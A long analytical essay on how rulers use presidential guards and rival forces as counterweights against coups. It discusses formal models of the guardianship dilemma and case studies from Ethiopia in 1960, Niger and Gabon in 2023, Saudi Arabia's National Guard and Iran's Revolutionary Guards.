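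Until the mid-1990s, France was often willing to rescue friendly governments, so their rulers had less need of counterweights. Mehrl and Choulis find the clearest effect just after independence and again after France changed this policy. In the mid-1990s, Niger's gendarmerie and Mali's National Police became independent of the armed forces. An existing force can therefore become a counterweight decades after its creation, and changing who commands it may provoke less opposition than recruiting a new one, though Ghana's officers objected strongly when Nkrumah changed who commanded his guard.

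Rulers of former French territories still risked a coup when they added new forces. In each of Mali, Algeria and Congo-Brazzaville, the army overthrew a ruler who was building up a new armed movement or militia. This supports the view that officers object more to the creation of new rivals at their expense than to existing ones.

Guards can react the same way when they are the ones about to lose out. After President Mathieu Kérékou of Benin lost the 1991 election, factions of his presidential guard faced disbandment and took part in coup attempts, as Mehrl and Choulis note.

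## When the guards themselves seize power

The guardsmen who joined coup attempts in Benin in the 1990s had lost their patron in an election. Guards have also turned on rulers who were still in office. Rome's Praetorian Guard killed several of the emperors it protected, and presidential guards tried to seize power in Cameroon in 1984 and in Burkina Faso in 2015, losing to the regular army both times. Guards are already inside the palace, so they don't have to fight or trick their way to the ruler as army plotters do.

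### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the guardianship dilemma. It rests on four premises:

1. A ruler has enemies he cannot defeat alone, such as plotters, rebels or foreign armies, so he needs an armed force.
2. The force must be strong enough to defeat them.
3. Its members can turn most of that strength against the ruler.
4. They would sometimes be better off ruling than serving him.

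If all four are true, a ruler who strengthens his guards also makes them more dangerous to him. If he keeps them weak for that reason, he risks losing to his enemies.

Creating a presidential guard moves the risk of a coup to another organisation without removing it. A unit that can hold the palace against the army can also hold it against the ruler. Some military spending, such as on submarines, is of little use in a coup, but a ruler equips his guard specifically to fight in the capital.

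The commitment problem that De Bruin describes doesn't help much here, because a guard commander who takes power himself doesn't need anyone's promise.

### When a strong enemy keeps a general loyal

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) question whether rulers who arm themselves against serious threats run a greater risk of a coup. They point out that a general who overthrows the ruler must then face the same enemies.

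In the model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Afterwards, whoever is in charge has to fight an outside threat, either a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. The general's chance of winning any fight is his strength divided by the combined strength of the two sides. The ruler's defences have a strength of 1, so a general with a strength of 4 has an 80% chance of taking power.

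Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and losing to either opponent is worth 0. Serving the present ruler is worth b, which lies somewhere in between, and attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it works. He stays loyal if

(chance of beating the threat) × (chance that the coup succeeds − b) ≤ c

The left side is what he gains from a coup before paying for it. It shrinks as the threat grows, because power is worth less to someone who will probably lose it soon, while the cost of the coup stays the same. The following table uses invented values of b = 0.4 and c = 0.2 for a general with a strength of 4:

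| Strength of the outside threat | Chance of beating it | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

This general attempts a coup if the threat is below 4 and otherwise stays loyal. If the ruler doubled the general's strength to 8, the general would stay loyal only against a threat of about 11.6 or more. So the ruler can safely give him a much bigger army only when the enemy is very strong.

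In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always choose a level of resources that keeps the general loyal. There are then no coups, although the army is sometimes too weak to do its job. To explain why coups happen, they assume that the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is small gives the general few resources, which keeps him loyal but leaves the country exposed if the threat is large. A ruler who thinks the threat is large gives him more, and the general uses them for a coup if he knows that the threat is small.

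The model also implies that a ruler does better to appoint the ablest general available and limit the general's troops and weapons, because those are expensive and competence is free. This contradicts the common view that dictators choose incompetent generals because they are safer. As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev cite what happened to Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the war with Iran.

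The model assumes that the ruler's own defences will fight for him, so it cannot directly explain why a palace guard would be loyal. It could be adapted by treating the guard's commander as the general and the regular army as the threat he will face once he holds the palace. A strong and hostile army would then keep the guard loyal. But the threat in the model always fights, whereas an army may decide to accept the coup. The commander's choice depends on whether he expects the army to fight, and he may be wrong.

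### Soldiers who let the ruler fall

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can also be disloyal by refusing to fight a popular uprising or rebellion that threatens the ruler. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who loses to outsiders ends up with nothing, but Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact. If officers expect to do as well under the rebels as under the present ruler, they have no reason to risk their lives for him, even if they would never attempt a coup.

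A competent army may not fight when the ruler needs it, which weakens the case for having one. Paine concludes that rulers favour competence only in narrow circumstances. A competent army is loyal when outsiders are radical enough to threaten the regime's whole elite, including the army's officers.

Presidential guards are often in that position even when the outsiders are moderate, since a new government has little use for the old ruler's guard. That is a good reason to rely on guards rather than ordinary soldiers against a rebellion. It doesn't guarantee that they will fight, as the Dominican police who took off their uniforms in 1965 showed, and it does nothing to prevent a coup by the guard itself.

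Some regimes have eased the dilemma by sharing power with their commanders. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that this is why regimes founded by rebels tend to last long. Rebel leaders had to delegate control to commanders to win, and their years of fighting together make later promises between them believable. A ruler who inherited his army or hired his guard can't easily copy this.

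### Ethiopia, December 1960

Emperor Haile Selassie's Imperial Bodyguard was better trained and equipped than most of Ethiopia's army, and it supplied the battalions the country sent to the Korean War. Its commander, Brigadier General Mengistu Neway, was one of the emperor's protégés. Mengistu's younger brother Germame, an American-educated district governor, had tried to build roads and schools but met resistance from local landlords. Germame persuaded Mengistu that a coup could succeed. The brothers recruited the security chief, Colonel Workneh Gebeyehu, and the police commissioner, Brigadier General Tsege Dibu.

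The plotters therefore ran the emperor's bodyguard, his police and much of his intelligence. A year earlier, Workneh had asked an Israeli adviser to mark the weak points of the capital, Addis Ababa, on a map and suggest how the Bodyguard could defend it against an army uprising. The map turned up among Workneh's possessions after the coup attempt.

On the evening of 13 December, while the emperor was on a state visit to Brazil, the plotters invited ministers and other notables to a palace for a supposed emergency meeting and took them hostage. Their men seized the radio station, the central bank, the telephone exchanges and the airport, and the Bodyguard surrounded the army's bases in the city.

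The next day Crown Prince Asfa Wossen announced a new government on the radio, with himself at its head. He said that life for the average Ethiopian had not changed in three thousand years. Whether he read the statement willingly is still disputed. The plotters offered the post of chief of staff to Mulugeta Buli, a former Bodyguard commander popular in the army, but he refused and became a hostage.

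The plotters then waited for the army to join them. Marcus (2007), in *Millennial Challenges*, reports that Bodyguard spokesmen told university students that the military was united behind the coup, which was false. General Merid Mengesha and other loyalist commanders, whom the plotters had failed to capture, used the delay to win over a tank squadron and the air force and to fly in about 1,000 soldiers from the provinces. The patriarch of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church issued a leaflet condemning the rebels as traitors. When students marched in support of the coup on 15 December, a loyalist platoon stopped them at the railway station.

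The army also rejected Mengistu's attempts at reconciliation. According to Marcus, this upset him so much that he ordered an attack to get the army's attention. Firing began shortly before three that afternoon. The most serious fighting was at the airport, where the loyalists needed to clear the way for the emperor's return. Many of the Bodyguard's soldiers had thought they were fighting for Haile Selassie and lost heart when they found out they were fighting against him.

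Haile Selassie was already on his way home. During a stop in Liberia he used American communications to contact Asmara, in the north of his empire, where a general told him that the army, the air force and the provincial heartland were loyal. By eight the next morning Merid could tell him that the outcome was not in doubt.

On 16 December the American ambassador went to the palace with the army's demand for unconditional surrender. Army units reached the gates while he was inside, and he and two colleagues escaped through a window. At about four o'clock the Neway brothers and another plotter shot the hostages, killing fifteen. Two survived unhurt by pretending to be dead. The emperor landed in Addis Ababa the following afternoon and drove past cheering crowds.

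Tsege died in the fighting and Workneh killed himself. Soldiers caught up with the brothers on 24 December. Germame died there, and the government hanged Mengistu in March 1961.

*Failed Coup of 1960* gives an official toll of 324 dead and 785 injured. *The Ethiopian Coup d'Etat of December 1960* (Clapham, 1968) notes that an Addis Ababa newspaper printed two completely inconsistent sets of figures. It also reports a Nairobi newspaper's estimate of about 2,000 dead and wounded. Even the lower toll makes this a very bloody coup attempt.

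Accounts also differ on what foreign governments did. Abebe (2025) argues in *“Invisible Hands” of the USA, UAR and USSR* that the American ambassador encouraged the plotters and promised them Egyptian help, while the Soviet embassy helped Merid. He relies heavily on memoirs and on what Mengistu told his interrogators, and Mengistu had good reason to spread the blame. In Marcus's account, American advisers helped the loyalists reach the emperor's plane by radio. The ambassador visited the palace several times, but he would have done so whether he was conspiring or mediating.

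When a guard and an army have separate commands, either can resist a coup by the other. In 1960 the army acted as the counterweight to the Bodyguard. Army commanders did not take orders from Mengistu, and they had tanks, aircraft and troops within reach of the capital. They may also have expected to do badly under a government run by the head of a rival force.

Haile Selassie survived, but he depended on the army much more than before. Country Studies' *The Attempted Coup of 1960 and Its Aftermath* says that the attempt also ended the monarchy's claim to universal acceptance. The army deposed him in September 1974.

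### Niger and Gabon, 2023

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard confined President Mohamed Bazoum to his residence in Niamey. General Tiani (also spelled Tchiani) had commanded the guard since 2011. The guard had put down a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office.

For most of the day it was unclear whether the army would accept what the guard had done. The president's office said the army and the national guard were ready to attack Tiani's men if they didn't back down. But that evening, officers from several services announced on television that they had removed Bazoum. The army's command endorsed them the next day, saying it wanted to protect the president and his family and avoid a deadly clash between the forces. Tiani declared himself head of state on 28 July.

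Journalists reported at the time that Bazoum had been planning to replace Tiani. If that is true, Tiani had much less to lose from a coup. Suppose the general in the earlier example expects to lose his post, so that b falls from 0.4 to 0.1. He would then attempt a coup against any threat weaker than 10, not only those weaker than 4.

A month later the guard in Gabon did much the same. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded the Republican Guard, had once been an aide to Omar Bongo, who was president from 1967 to 2009 and was succeeded by his son Ali. Early on 30 August 2023 the electoral authorities declared that Ali Bongo had won another term in a disputed election. Within minutes, officers from the guard, the army and the police appeared on television to annul the result. Soldiers held Bongo in his residence, where he recorded a video asking friends abroad to "make noise". Crowds celebrated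 in the capital, and the officers named Oligui the country's leader the same day.

A lieutenant from the same guard had tried to overthrow Bongo in January 2019, while the president was in Morocco recovering from a stroke. The lieutenant and a few men took over the state radio station and called on people to rise up. Neither the guard nor the army followed him, and security forces ended the attempt within hours.

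### Why two guards won and the Bodyguard lost

Tiani and Oligui held their presidents captive from the start, while Mengistu did not hold the emperor. This fits Matthews's finding that coups rarely fail once the plotters have captured the ruler. Haile Selassie could speak to his generals from abroad, broadcast to the country and come back, and Mengistu would have struggled to explain that return to Bodyguard soldiers who believed they were serving the emperor. Being abroad isn't enough to save a ruler, though, since Nkrumah was abroad when he was overthrown in 1966.

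The army's decision probably mattered at least as much as the ruler's whereabouts. Mengistu expected the army to join him or at least negotiate, but it attacked. Niger's army threatened to attack, then accepted the coup. In Gabon, officers from other services stood beside the guard's officers in the first broadcast, so the guard had no obvious opponent. In the adapted version of McMahon and Slantchev's model, Mengistu faced a strong threat he had mistaken for a weak one, while the threats to Tiani and Oligui disappeared when the armies accepted their coups.

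Holding the president may have helped produce that acceptance. Niger's commanders could not storm the residence without risking Bazoum's life, and they gave his safety as a reason for standing aside, though they may also have wanted a respectable excuse. Mengistu's hostages protected him less, because the army was willing to attack the palace while they were inside.

The rulers' political support also differed. Bongo had just claimed victory in an election that many Gabonese thought he had stolen, whereas crowds in Addis Ababa cheered for the emperor. Foreign governments did not change the outcome of either coup in 2023. ECOWAS threatened to use force if Niger's new rulers did not restore Bazoum within a week, but it never followed through, and French troops based in Niger and Gabon did not intervene.

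Three cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. Gabon's two attempts make a useful comparison because the country, the president and the guard were the same. In 2019 a junior officer acted without holding the president, while in 2023 the guard's commander had the president under arrest. But Singh found that coups from the top succeed more often, which would predict the same results, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of capture.

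### Foreign training and elite units

In *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Journal of Democracy, February 2026), Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes apply a version of the guardianship dilemma to American military aid in West Africa, covering army special forces as well as presidential guards. They argue that governments facing jihadist attacks have built small elite units with foreign training and equipment, while neglecting defence ministries, promotion systems and civilian oversight. The elite units do the hardest fighting and suffer the heaviest losses. They become close-knit and start to see themselves as the state's real protectors. When civilian leaders lose legitimacy, these units have both the confidence and the ability to remove them.

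Their main example is the failed coup attempt in Benin in December 2025, led by members of the army's Special Forces Group. They also cite coups in Mali (2020 and 2021), Guinea (2021, by special forces), Burkina Faso (two in 2022) and Niger (2023). They would keep the elite units, but want the United States to spend more on military education and oversight, and to make equipment and training conditional on fair promotion and discipline across the whole army.

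The list shows that elite units have led many recent coups, but it includes only coups and coup attempts. Showing that foreign training raises the risk would also require knowing how many units received similar training and never attempted a coup. Soldiers from Senegal and Ghana, for example, have trained with American special forces for years without overthrowing their governments. Insurgencies bring in foreign trainers, but they also discredit governments and anger soldiers, so coups could be more common where foreigners train troops even if the training had no effect.

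Benin is a weak example of the effects of American aid in particular, because it received little compared with some of its neighbours, as Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes acknowledge. Niger doesn't fit well either, because a palace guard is not primarily a counterterrorism force and the commander of Niger's guard may have acted to keep his job. Gabon, which they don't discuss, had a coup by its guard despite having no jihadist insurgency. In April 2024 Kennedy Ochieng' Opalo offered a different explanation in the same journal, attributing Africa's recent coups more to democracy's failure to deliver than to any fondness for military rule.

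Training may affect who leads coups more than how often they happen. If officers in Mali and Burkina Faso were angry enough about the war to overthrow their governments anyway, the best trained among them would be the most likely to try and to succeed. Better training for elite units would then make coups more likely to succeed without making soldiers more willing to attempt them.

These coups also fit McMahon and Slantchev's model poorly. Mali and Burkina Faso faced dangerous insurgencies, which under the model should have made officers more loyal. But the model gives a general the same chance of beating the enemy whether he serves the ruler or replaces him. Burkina Faso's officers said their governments were losing the war and claimed they could fight it better. If officers believe that, a serious threat gives them a reason to attempt a coup. As Paine would expect when outsiders threaten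 the whole elite, the soldiers did not desert to the jihadists, but fear of the jihadists did not keep them loyal to their presidents.

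## Recruiting guards by kinship and tribe in Saudi Arabia

Rulers often try to keep their guards loyal by recruiting men whose fortunes depend on the ruler's family, such as relatives, members of his tribe or people from his home region. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya relied on a guard of fellow tribesmen. But the method can fail. The guard that overthrew Ali Bongo of Gabon in 2023 had recruited heavily from his family's ethnic group. Saudi Arabia has used the method on an unusually large scale. Its National Guard grew out of tribal levies that fought for the kingdom's founder, and no military coup has ever succeeded there.

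### Identity, dependence and fear

Recruiting by kinship can produce loyalty in three ways. A guard who shares the ruler's tribe or faith may think it shameful to betray him. If his wages, house and children's schooling come from the ruler, he may stay loyal to keep them. He may also stay loyal because he expects a new government to kill or imprison him for his ties to the old one.

The earlier invented example of the guard officer shows how much each could matter. He stood to lose his post if a coup succeeded, which is a form of material dependence, and he resisted if he thought its chance of success, p, was below 50%. Suppose shame would also reduce the value of standing aside by 0.5, whoever won. Standing aside is then worth −p − 0.5 and resisting is still worth 1 − 3p, so he resists when p is below 75%. Suppose instead that he would feel no shame, but the plotters would punish him equally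 harshly whether he fought or not. Standing aside is then worth −2p and resisting is still worth 1 − 3p, so he resists unless the coup is certain to succeed.

Quinlivan describes this kind of fear in Iraq, where the security services had taken part in the regime's crimes and so could not simply change sides. Kurdish rebels captured a prison that 300 secret policemen and guards were defending, and a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived.

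Fear of a successor won't deter a guard commander who plans to take power himself. Dependence on wages is also a weak restraint, since guards who seize the treasury can pay themselves. Shared identity might still restrain guards who believe that only the ruler's family may govern, but it doesn't settle whom they should obey when two members of that family quarrel.

Ruling families are also too small to fill a large force. Quinlivan calculated that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. He put the Saudi royal family at 0.2% of the population, or roughly 40,000 people at the time. Princes could command a large guard, but most of its soldiers had to come from outside the family.

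### From the White Army to the National Guard

Ibn Saud, who founded the modern kingdom in 1932, conquered most of Arabia with men from Najd, its central region, and with the Ikhwan, a religious militia of settled Bedouin. Some of the Ikhwan revolted in the late 1920s, and he defeated them by 1930. The loyal units became an irregular force known as the White Army, after its men's robes. Quinlivan notes that the National Guard still recruited from the tribes that had sided with Ibn Saud in the revolt, while the army drew heavily on the Hejaz, the western region he had conquered.

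According to *A Family Affair* (Teitelbaum 2003), King Saud, Ibn Saud's son and successor, formally established the Guard in May 1955 from six brigades of irregulars. A decree the following year ordered its men to pray on time and threatened severe punishment for anyone who failed to without good reason. The Guard later had its own preachers in the ranks and sponsored an annual festival of Bedouin poetry and sword dancing. It therefore cultivated a shared identity in addition to relying on the one recruits brought with them.

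Saud put two of his sons in command, one after the other. Their uncle Abdullah took over in the early 1960s (accounts range from 1962 to 1964) and kept the post until 2010, five years after he became king. He built hospitals, schools and housing for the guardsmen, partly because he could not spend his whole budget on weapons. Around 2000, American experts estimated that the Guard supported up to a million Saudis through pay, medical care and education. By then Abdullah was also recruiting outside Najd, and the Guard had more qualified applicants than places. The soldiers' origins were becoming more varied, but a weak economy made many of their families more dependent on the job.

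Estimates of the Guard's size vary widely. It had two mechanised brigades in 1992. In 1998 it had three, along with five infantry brigades, while the regular army had nine brigades in all. A senior American official put the Guard's full-time strength at 105,000 in early 2001, close to that of the army. About 25,000 part-time tribal levies, the Fowj, also served under leaders the regime had chosen for their loyalty. Later estimates are about 125,000 full-time troops and 28,000 levies.

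### Keeping the Guard and the army apart

After a defence survey in 1974, the government moved much of the army to new military cities near the borders and likely invasion routes. It put the Guard's larger units at Hofuf, near the eastern oil installations, and at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il. Quinlivan says this placed the Guard between the capital and the army. The separation was incomplete, because the army kept troops around Riyadh.

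The Guard and the regular forces had separate ministers, war plans and communications. They held one liaison meeting a month, and to fight together, each would have had to send the other an officer with a radio. The United States also trained them separately. It had run a mission for the regular forces since 1951, and in 1973 it agreed to modernise the Guard under a different programme. When the US Army proposed a contractor for that work, Abdullah rejected it and insisted on another American company, Vinnell.

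These arrangements made it hard for officers in the two forces to plot together. They also made it harder for the forces to fight a foreign enemy, but the royal family counted on the United States to defend the country.

The Guard was more lightly armed than the army it was supposed to check. It had armoured cars and artillery but no tanks and little air defence, and Teitelbaum thought the regular forces could easily defeat it. RANE (2015) reported that the army still had all the kingdom's main battle tanks and most of its heavy artillery. Teitelbaum suggested that the family either thought a coup was unlikely or wanted to limit what Abdullah could do with the Guard. If the second explanation is right, his relatives kept it weak because he might use it against them.

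### Plots in the regular forces

In May 1955 the authorities uncovered a plot near the town of Ta'if by about a hundred army officers who reportedly wanted a military government like Egypt's. Teitelbaum thinks this helped persuade King Saud to establish the Guard. But he also cites the historian Sarah Yizraeli, who attributes the plot largely to a pay cut and resentment of the Guard's growth. Both could be true, because the White Army existed before the king reorganised it as the Guard. In that case, the force's growth helped provoke the plot, which then helped persuade the king to reorganise it, as De Bruin's findings on new forces would suggest.

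In October 1962, four Saudi air crews defected to Egypt with their aircraft. The next month the authorities discovered that another group of pilots, all members of the royal family, was planning a coup. These pilots also escaped to Egypt. Their plot is evidence against the idea that kinship guarantees loyalty, because the royal family had the most to lose from a change of regime.

The largest known plot came to light in the summer of 1969. It involved several hundred officers, about a hundred of them from the air force, who reportedly planned to bomb the royal palace, kill the king and senior princes, and declare a republic. There were reports of another plot, involving air force personnel at Tabuk, in 1977.

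None of these plots led to open fighting, so they don't show whether the Guard could have beaten the army. The Guard also wouldn't have been much use against bombers in 1969. The government protected itself mainly by making arrests and disarming its own forces. It grounded the air force after the 1962 and 1969 plots, removed the batteries from tanks in 1962, and for a time after 1969 let aircraft fly only without munitions. After the 1977 plot it doubled the pay of everyone in the armed services and civil service.

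The Guard may still have deterred plotters from trying to seize the capital on the ground. The 1969 plotters might have chosen to bomb the palace because they expected the Guard to stop their troops. But air force officers could have chosen bombing simply because they had aircraft.

### The Grand Mosque and other tests

On 20 November 1979, several hundred armed men seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and declared that one of them was the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. The government took about two weeks to retake the mosque. StrategyPage (2012), a military news site, credits the Guard. Other accounts describe failed early assaults and give much of the credit to the army and the interior ministry's troops, who had advice from French specialists.

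The leader of the attack, Juhayman al-Utaybi, had served in the Guard for many years, and his family had belonged to the Ikhwan. He came from the tribal and religious background that the Guard prized, but he had concluded that the royal family had betrayed its religion. Shared identity can turn people against a ruler if they believe he no longer represents it. But the Guard as a whole didn't join him.

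The seizure was a religious revolt rather than a coup attempt, since Juhayman had left the Guard and no faction of the government took part. The Guard also fought Iraqi troops at the border town of Khafji in 1991, took part in operations against al-Qaeda between 2003 and 2006, and helped suppress protests in Bahrain in 2011. These operations are evidence that it would fight foreigners, jihadists and protesters, but not that it would fire on the Saudi army.

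### A balance between princes

The Guard's clearest political test came in March 1964, when King Saud tried to take back powers he had lost to his half-brother, Crown Prince Faisal. Senior clerics decided that Saud should remain king but Faisal should keep the powers. Saud rejected this and placed the Royal Guard, a smaller force that served as his bodyguard, around his palace.

Faisal had the National Guard surround the palace and ordered the Royal Guard to withdraw. The Royal Guard refused until officers loyal to Faisal arrested its commander, one of Saud's sons. Saud gave up the throne that November. Both guards recruited mainly from Najd and served the same dynasty but took opposite sides, so their commanders seem to have mattered more than their shared origins.

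Later princes used the security forces as bases for their own branches of the family. Abdullah's half-brother Sultan ran the defence ministry from 1962, and Sultan's full brother Nayef ran internal security from 1975. Abdullah had no full brothers to support him. *King Abdullah and the Saudi Arabian National Guard* (2026) describes the Guard as the main instrument of Abdullah's rise from unlikely candidate to king. Fahd, another of Sultan's full brothers, tried and failed to take the Guard from Abdullah when he became king in 1982.

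Sultan and Abdullah had separate communications, so each could move troops without telling the other. This separation helped prevent their officers from conspiring together, but it also would have let either prince attack the other by surprise. The Guard protected the whole family from the army and also protected Abdullah from his half-brothers.

### The removal of Prince Miteb

Abdullah gave his son Miteb command of the Guard and a cabinet seat in November 2010, and made the Guard a ministry in 2013. After Abdullah died in 2015, the new king, Salman, steadily transferred power to his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. Mohammed became defence minister that year, and in 2017 he replaced Nayef's son as crown prince, which ended that family's hold on the interior ministry. The Quint describes the Guard as the last of the "power ministries" outside Mohammed's control.

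On 4 November 2017 the king dismissed Miteb, and the authorities detained him and more than 200 other prominent people in what they called an anti-corruption campaign. They freed him just over three weeks later. Al-Monitor (2017) described the Guard as the long-standing power centre of Abdullah's branch and of the Shammar, his mother's tribe. The American Conservative's *Will Backlash Against Prince Purge Begin Within Military?* suggested that removing Miteb might be the crown prince's "fatal mistake".

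No Guard unit is known to have resisted Miteb's dismissal, though men loyal mainly to Abdullah's branch of the family would have had reason to. They may have obeyed because the state provided their pay and benefits and would continue to do so under a new minister. They may also have been loyal to the king or the dynasty, which the dismissal did not threaten. Either motive could explain their obedience without fear of the new minister, who was replacing their commander, not disbanding the Guard.

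The change ended the balance between branches of the family but not the balance between the two forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that keeping separate ministries for the Guard and defence still blocked threats from either, although it saw a longer-term move towards consolidation. Mohammed no longer had to worry about a rival prince commanding the Guard, and other princes had lost the main force that could have protected them from him.

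Prince Abdullah bin Bandar has been the Guard's minister since 2018. Unlike Miteb, he has no military or security training, and the Middle East Institute presumes that his loyalty was part of his appeal. He still held the post at the 2026 pilgrimage to Mecca, and the king kept all existing ministers when he reconstituted the cabinet that August (Soomro, *Saudi Arabia King orders cabinet reshuffle*, 2026). The Guard also still has its own staff college, where the acting head of the military industries authority lectured in October 2026 (Arab News, *Saudi minister outlines military localization drive in lecture at National Guard college*, 2026). SWP's *A Fourth Saudi State* (2026) judged that, as of late 2025, no remaining opposition could threaten the crown prince's rule.

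### Other explanations for the absence of coups

Oil money may have kept officers content with or without a Guard to stop them. Family rule may also have helped, because princes held posts throughout the armed forces and could watch other officers. American protection allowed the kings to keep their army small and distant. When the government grounded its air force in 1962, it asked the United States to patrol Saudi airspace. The relationship remains close. The two countries signed a strategic defence agreement during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, as Al-Bilad's *المملكة في عام 1447هـ.. إنجازات نوعية ومكتسبات وطنية* (2026) recounts.

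The timing of events does little to distinguish between these explanations. Between 1973 and 1975, oil revenue soared, the United States deepened its military ties with the kingdom, the government planned new bases for the army, and Vinnell began training the Guard. The number of known plots fell after the 1970s, which would be expected under each explanation.

The fall in oil revenue from the mid-1980s is a better test. If money alone had kept officers loyal, plots should have become more common. The authorities reportedly arrested several junior air force officers as Islamists around April 1996, but nothing on the scale of 1969 is known. This is some evidence against the oil explanation, although the government may have protected military pay while cutting other spending, and it may have kept some plots secret.

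It would help more to compare Saudi Arabia with other monarchies, particularly those with oil but no tribal guard and those with a tribal guard but little oil. King Idris of Libya had both oil and a tribal force, but Gaddafi overthrew him in a coup in 1969 while he was abroad. One case can't settle the question, and Libya differed from Saudi Arabia in other ways, including its lack of a large ruling family with members throughout the government. In *State and Army in the Middle East and North Africa*, Cronin looks for broad similarities between the region's armies but argues that national conditions also shaped each country's history.

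The most direct evidence of whether the Guard deterred coups would be records of what Saudi plotters thought. The case for deterrence would be stronger if the officers arrested in 1969 told their interrogators that they had given up a ground attack because of the Guard. It would be weaker if they hardly mentioned the Guard and worried mainly about informers or American intervention. To learn why the guardsmen stayed loyal, researchers would need to know how they reacted when the government cut their benefits, or when a prince they trusted asked them to disobey the king.

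## Iran's Revolutionary Guards as an army built on ideology

Rulers who can't fill a guard with relatives and tribesmen can recruit people who share their beliefs. Believers may come from any family or region, so the force can grow much larger, and training can strengthen their beliefs. Iran has done this since its 1979 revolution. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards) has outlasted a hostile officer corps, eight years of war with Iraq and several waves of mass protest. No coup has succeeded against the Islamic Republic. In 2026, however, it became hard to tell whether the Guards were still obeying the country's religious leadership or directing it.

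### Loyalty to a cause

A guard's belief in a cause protects the ruler well against enemies of the cause but poorly against rivals who share it, because the guard has reason to defend the ruler only while the ruler seems to serve the cause. In the earlier invented example, a guard officer resisted a coup if he put its chance of success, p, below 50%, and shame at standing aside, worth 0.5, raised this threshold to 75%. Suppose the plotters convince him that the ruler has betrayed the revolution and that they are rescuing it. He would then feel the same shame about fighting them instead. Resisting is now worth 0.5 − 3p and standing aside is worth −p, so he resists only if p is below 25%.

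Belief is also harder to check than ancestry. Recruits can pretend to be devout to get a job, and sincere ones may change their minds. A government that relies on ideology therefore needs people to screen its soldiers, teach them and report on them.

### The army the revolution inherited

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini and his followers took over an army of more than 400,000. Its officers had sworn loyalty to the Shah, and the United States had supplied much of its equipment and training. Its soldiers had helped to overthrow Mosaddeq in 1953 and had shot demonstrators in Tehran in September 1978. On 11 February 1979, the generals declared the army neutral and the monarchy collapsed. The revolutionaries had benefited from the kind of disloyalty that Paine describes, but the army might also let their own government fall.

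Some left-wing groups wanted to abolish the army. Khomeini kept it, partly because the new government faced a Kurdish revolt and had a hostile neighbour in Iraq. Revolutionary courts executed dozens of senior officers. By a common estimate, purges had removed about 12,000 people from the armed forces by the time Iraq invaded in September 1980.

Khomeini ordered the creation of a second force, the Revolutionary Guards. Williams (2026), in *Guards consolidating power in Mojtaba Khamenei's Iran*, writes that its mandate, separate from that of the regular forces, was to protect the revolution from internal and external threats. The first Guards came largely from armed groups that had supported Khomeini during the revolution.

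The constitution of December 1979 made this division of work permanent. Under Article 143 the army defends the country's independence and territory, and under Article 150 the Guards defend the revolution and its achievements. The two jobs overlap because Article 143 also makes the army responsible for protecting the order of the Islamic Republic. Article 150 doesn't define the revolution's achievements, so Guards commanders have been able to argue that all sorts of policies threaten those achievements. The supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state, appoints the commanders of both forces, so the army's commander cannot order the Guards to stand down.

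### The Nojeh plot

Officers who had survived the first purges soon tried to overthrow the new government. *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski 2002) recounts that several hundred serving and retired paratroopers set out on the night of 9–10 July 1980 for the Nojeh (also spelled Nuzhih) air base, near Hamadan. They planned to seize the base and use its aircraft to bomb Khomeini's house and other targets in Tehran. The government already knew of the plot and arrested many of the paratroopers as they arrived, and several hundred more people over the following days.

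The US State Department's *Editorial Note* reports more than 500 arrests in the armed forces, including those of 20 air force pilots. The CIA's *Iran*, a memorandum on unrest in the Iranian military, reported that coup plotting had apparently become widespread but that officers lacked support among enlisted men. Such officers would have trouble staging a coup even without a counterweight, because their own troops might not follow them.

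Army intelligence, the Guards' intelligence unit, the revolutionary committees (neighbourhood security groups) and the prime minister's intelligence office all helped break up the plot. Accounts differ on who revealed it. In the official one, a pilot lost his nerve the night before the planned coup and confessed to Ali Khamenei, the cleric who later became supreme leader. Others credit informers from Iran's communist party. Some say that Iraq, which had supported the plotters, betrayed them so that Iran would lock up its best pilots. Little evidence supports this last version, and a conspiracy of several hundred people could have leaked in many ways.

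The Nojeh plot is better evidence for having several intelligence services, since one could catch plotters whom another had missed, than for the Guards' strength in combat. It doesn't show that the Guards could have beaten the army, because the government stopped the plot before any fighting began. The Guards would also have had trouble stopping the bombers, as the Saudi National Guard would have in 1969.

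Some estimates put the number of people purged after this success at 2,000 to 4,000, and Gasiorowski argues that the purge significantly weakened the armed forces just as Iraq was preparing to invade. The plot also helped persuade Iran's leaders that powerful enemies were trying to destroy them, and they treated their opponents more harshly. After Iraq attacked, the government released some of the imprisoned pilots to fly combat missions.

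### From militia to parallel army

In the summer of 1980 the Guards were still a lightly armed militia. The war with Iraq gave them a reason to expand, and the army's weakness allowed it. By the mid-1980s they had well over 100,000 men. In September 1985 Khomeini ordered them to form their own ground, naval and air forces, which duplicated the army's. The Guards also began firing ballistic missiles at Iraq that year, and they have controlled most of Iran's missiles ever since.

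Iran's leaders could send the Guards to the front because the revolutionary committees were keeping order at home, whereas Saddam Hussein at first held his Republican Guard back. The Guards suffered very heavy losses, particularly in infantry assaults, where they and their volunteers often attacked with little armour or air support. Their willingness to attack this way is some of the best evidence that many of them believed in their mission, though they were fighting a foreign invader rather than other Iranians.

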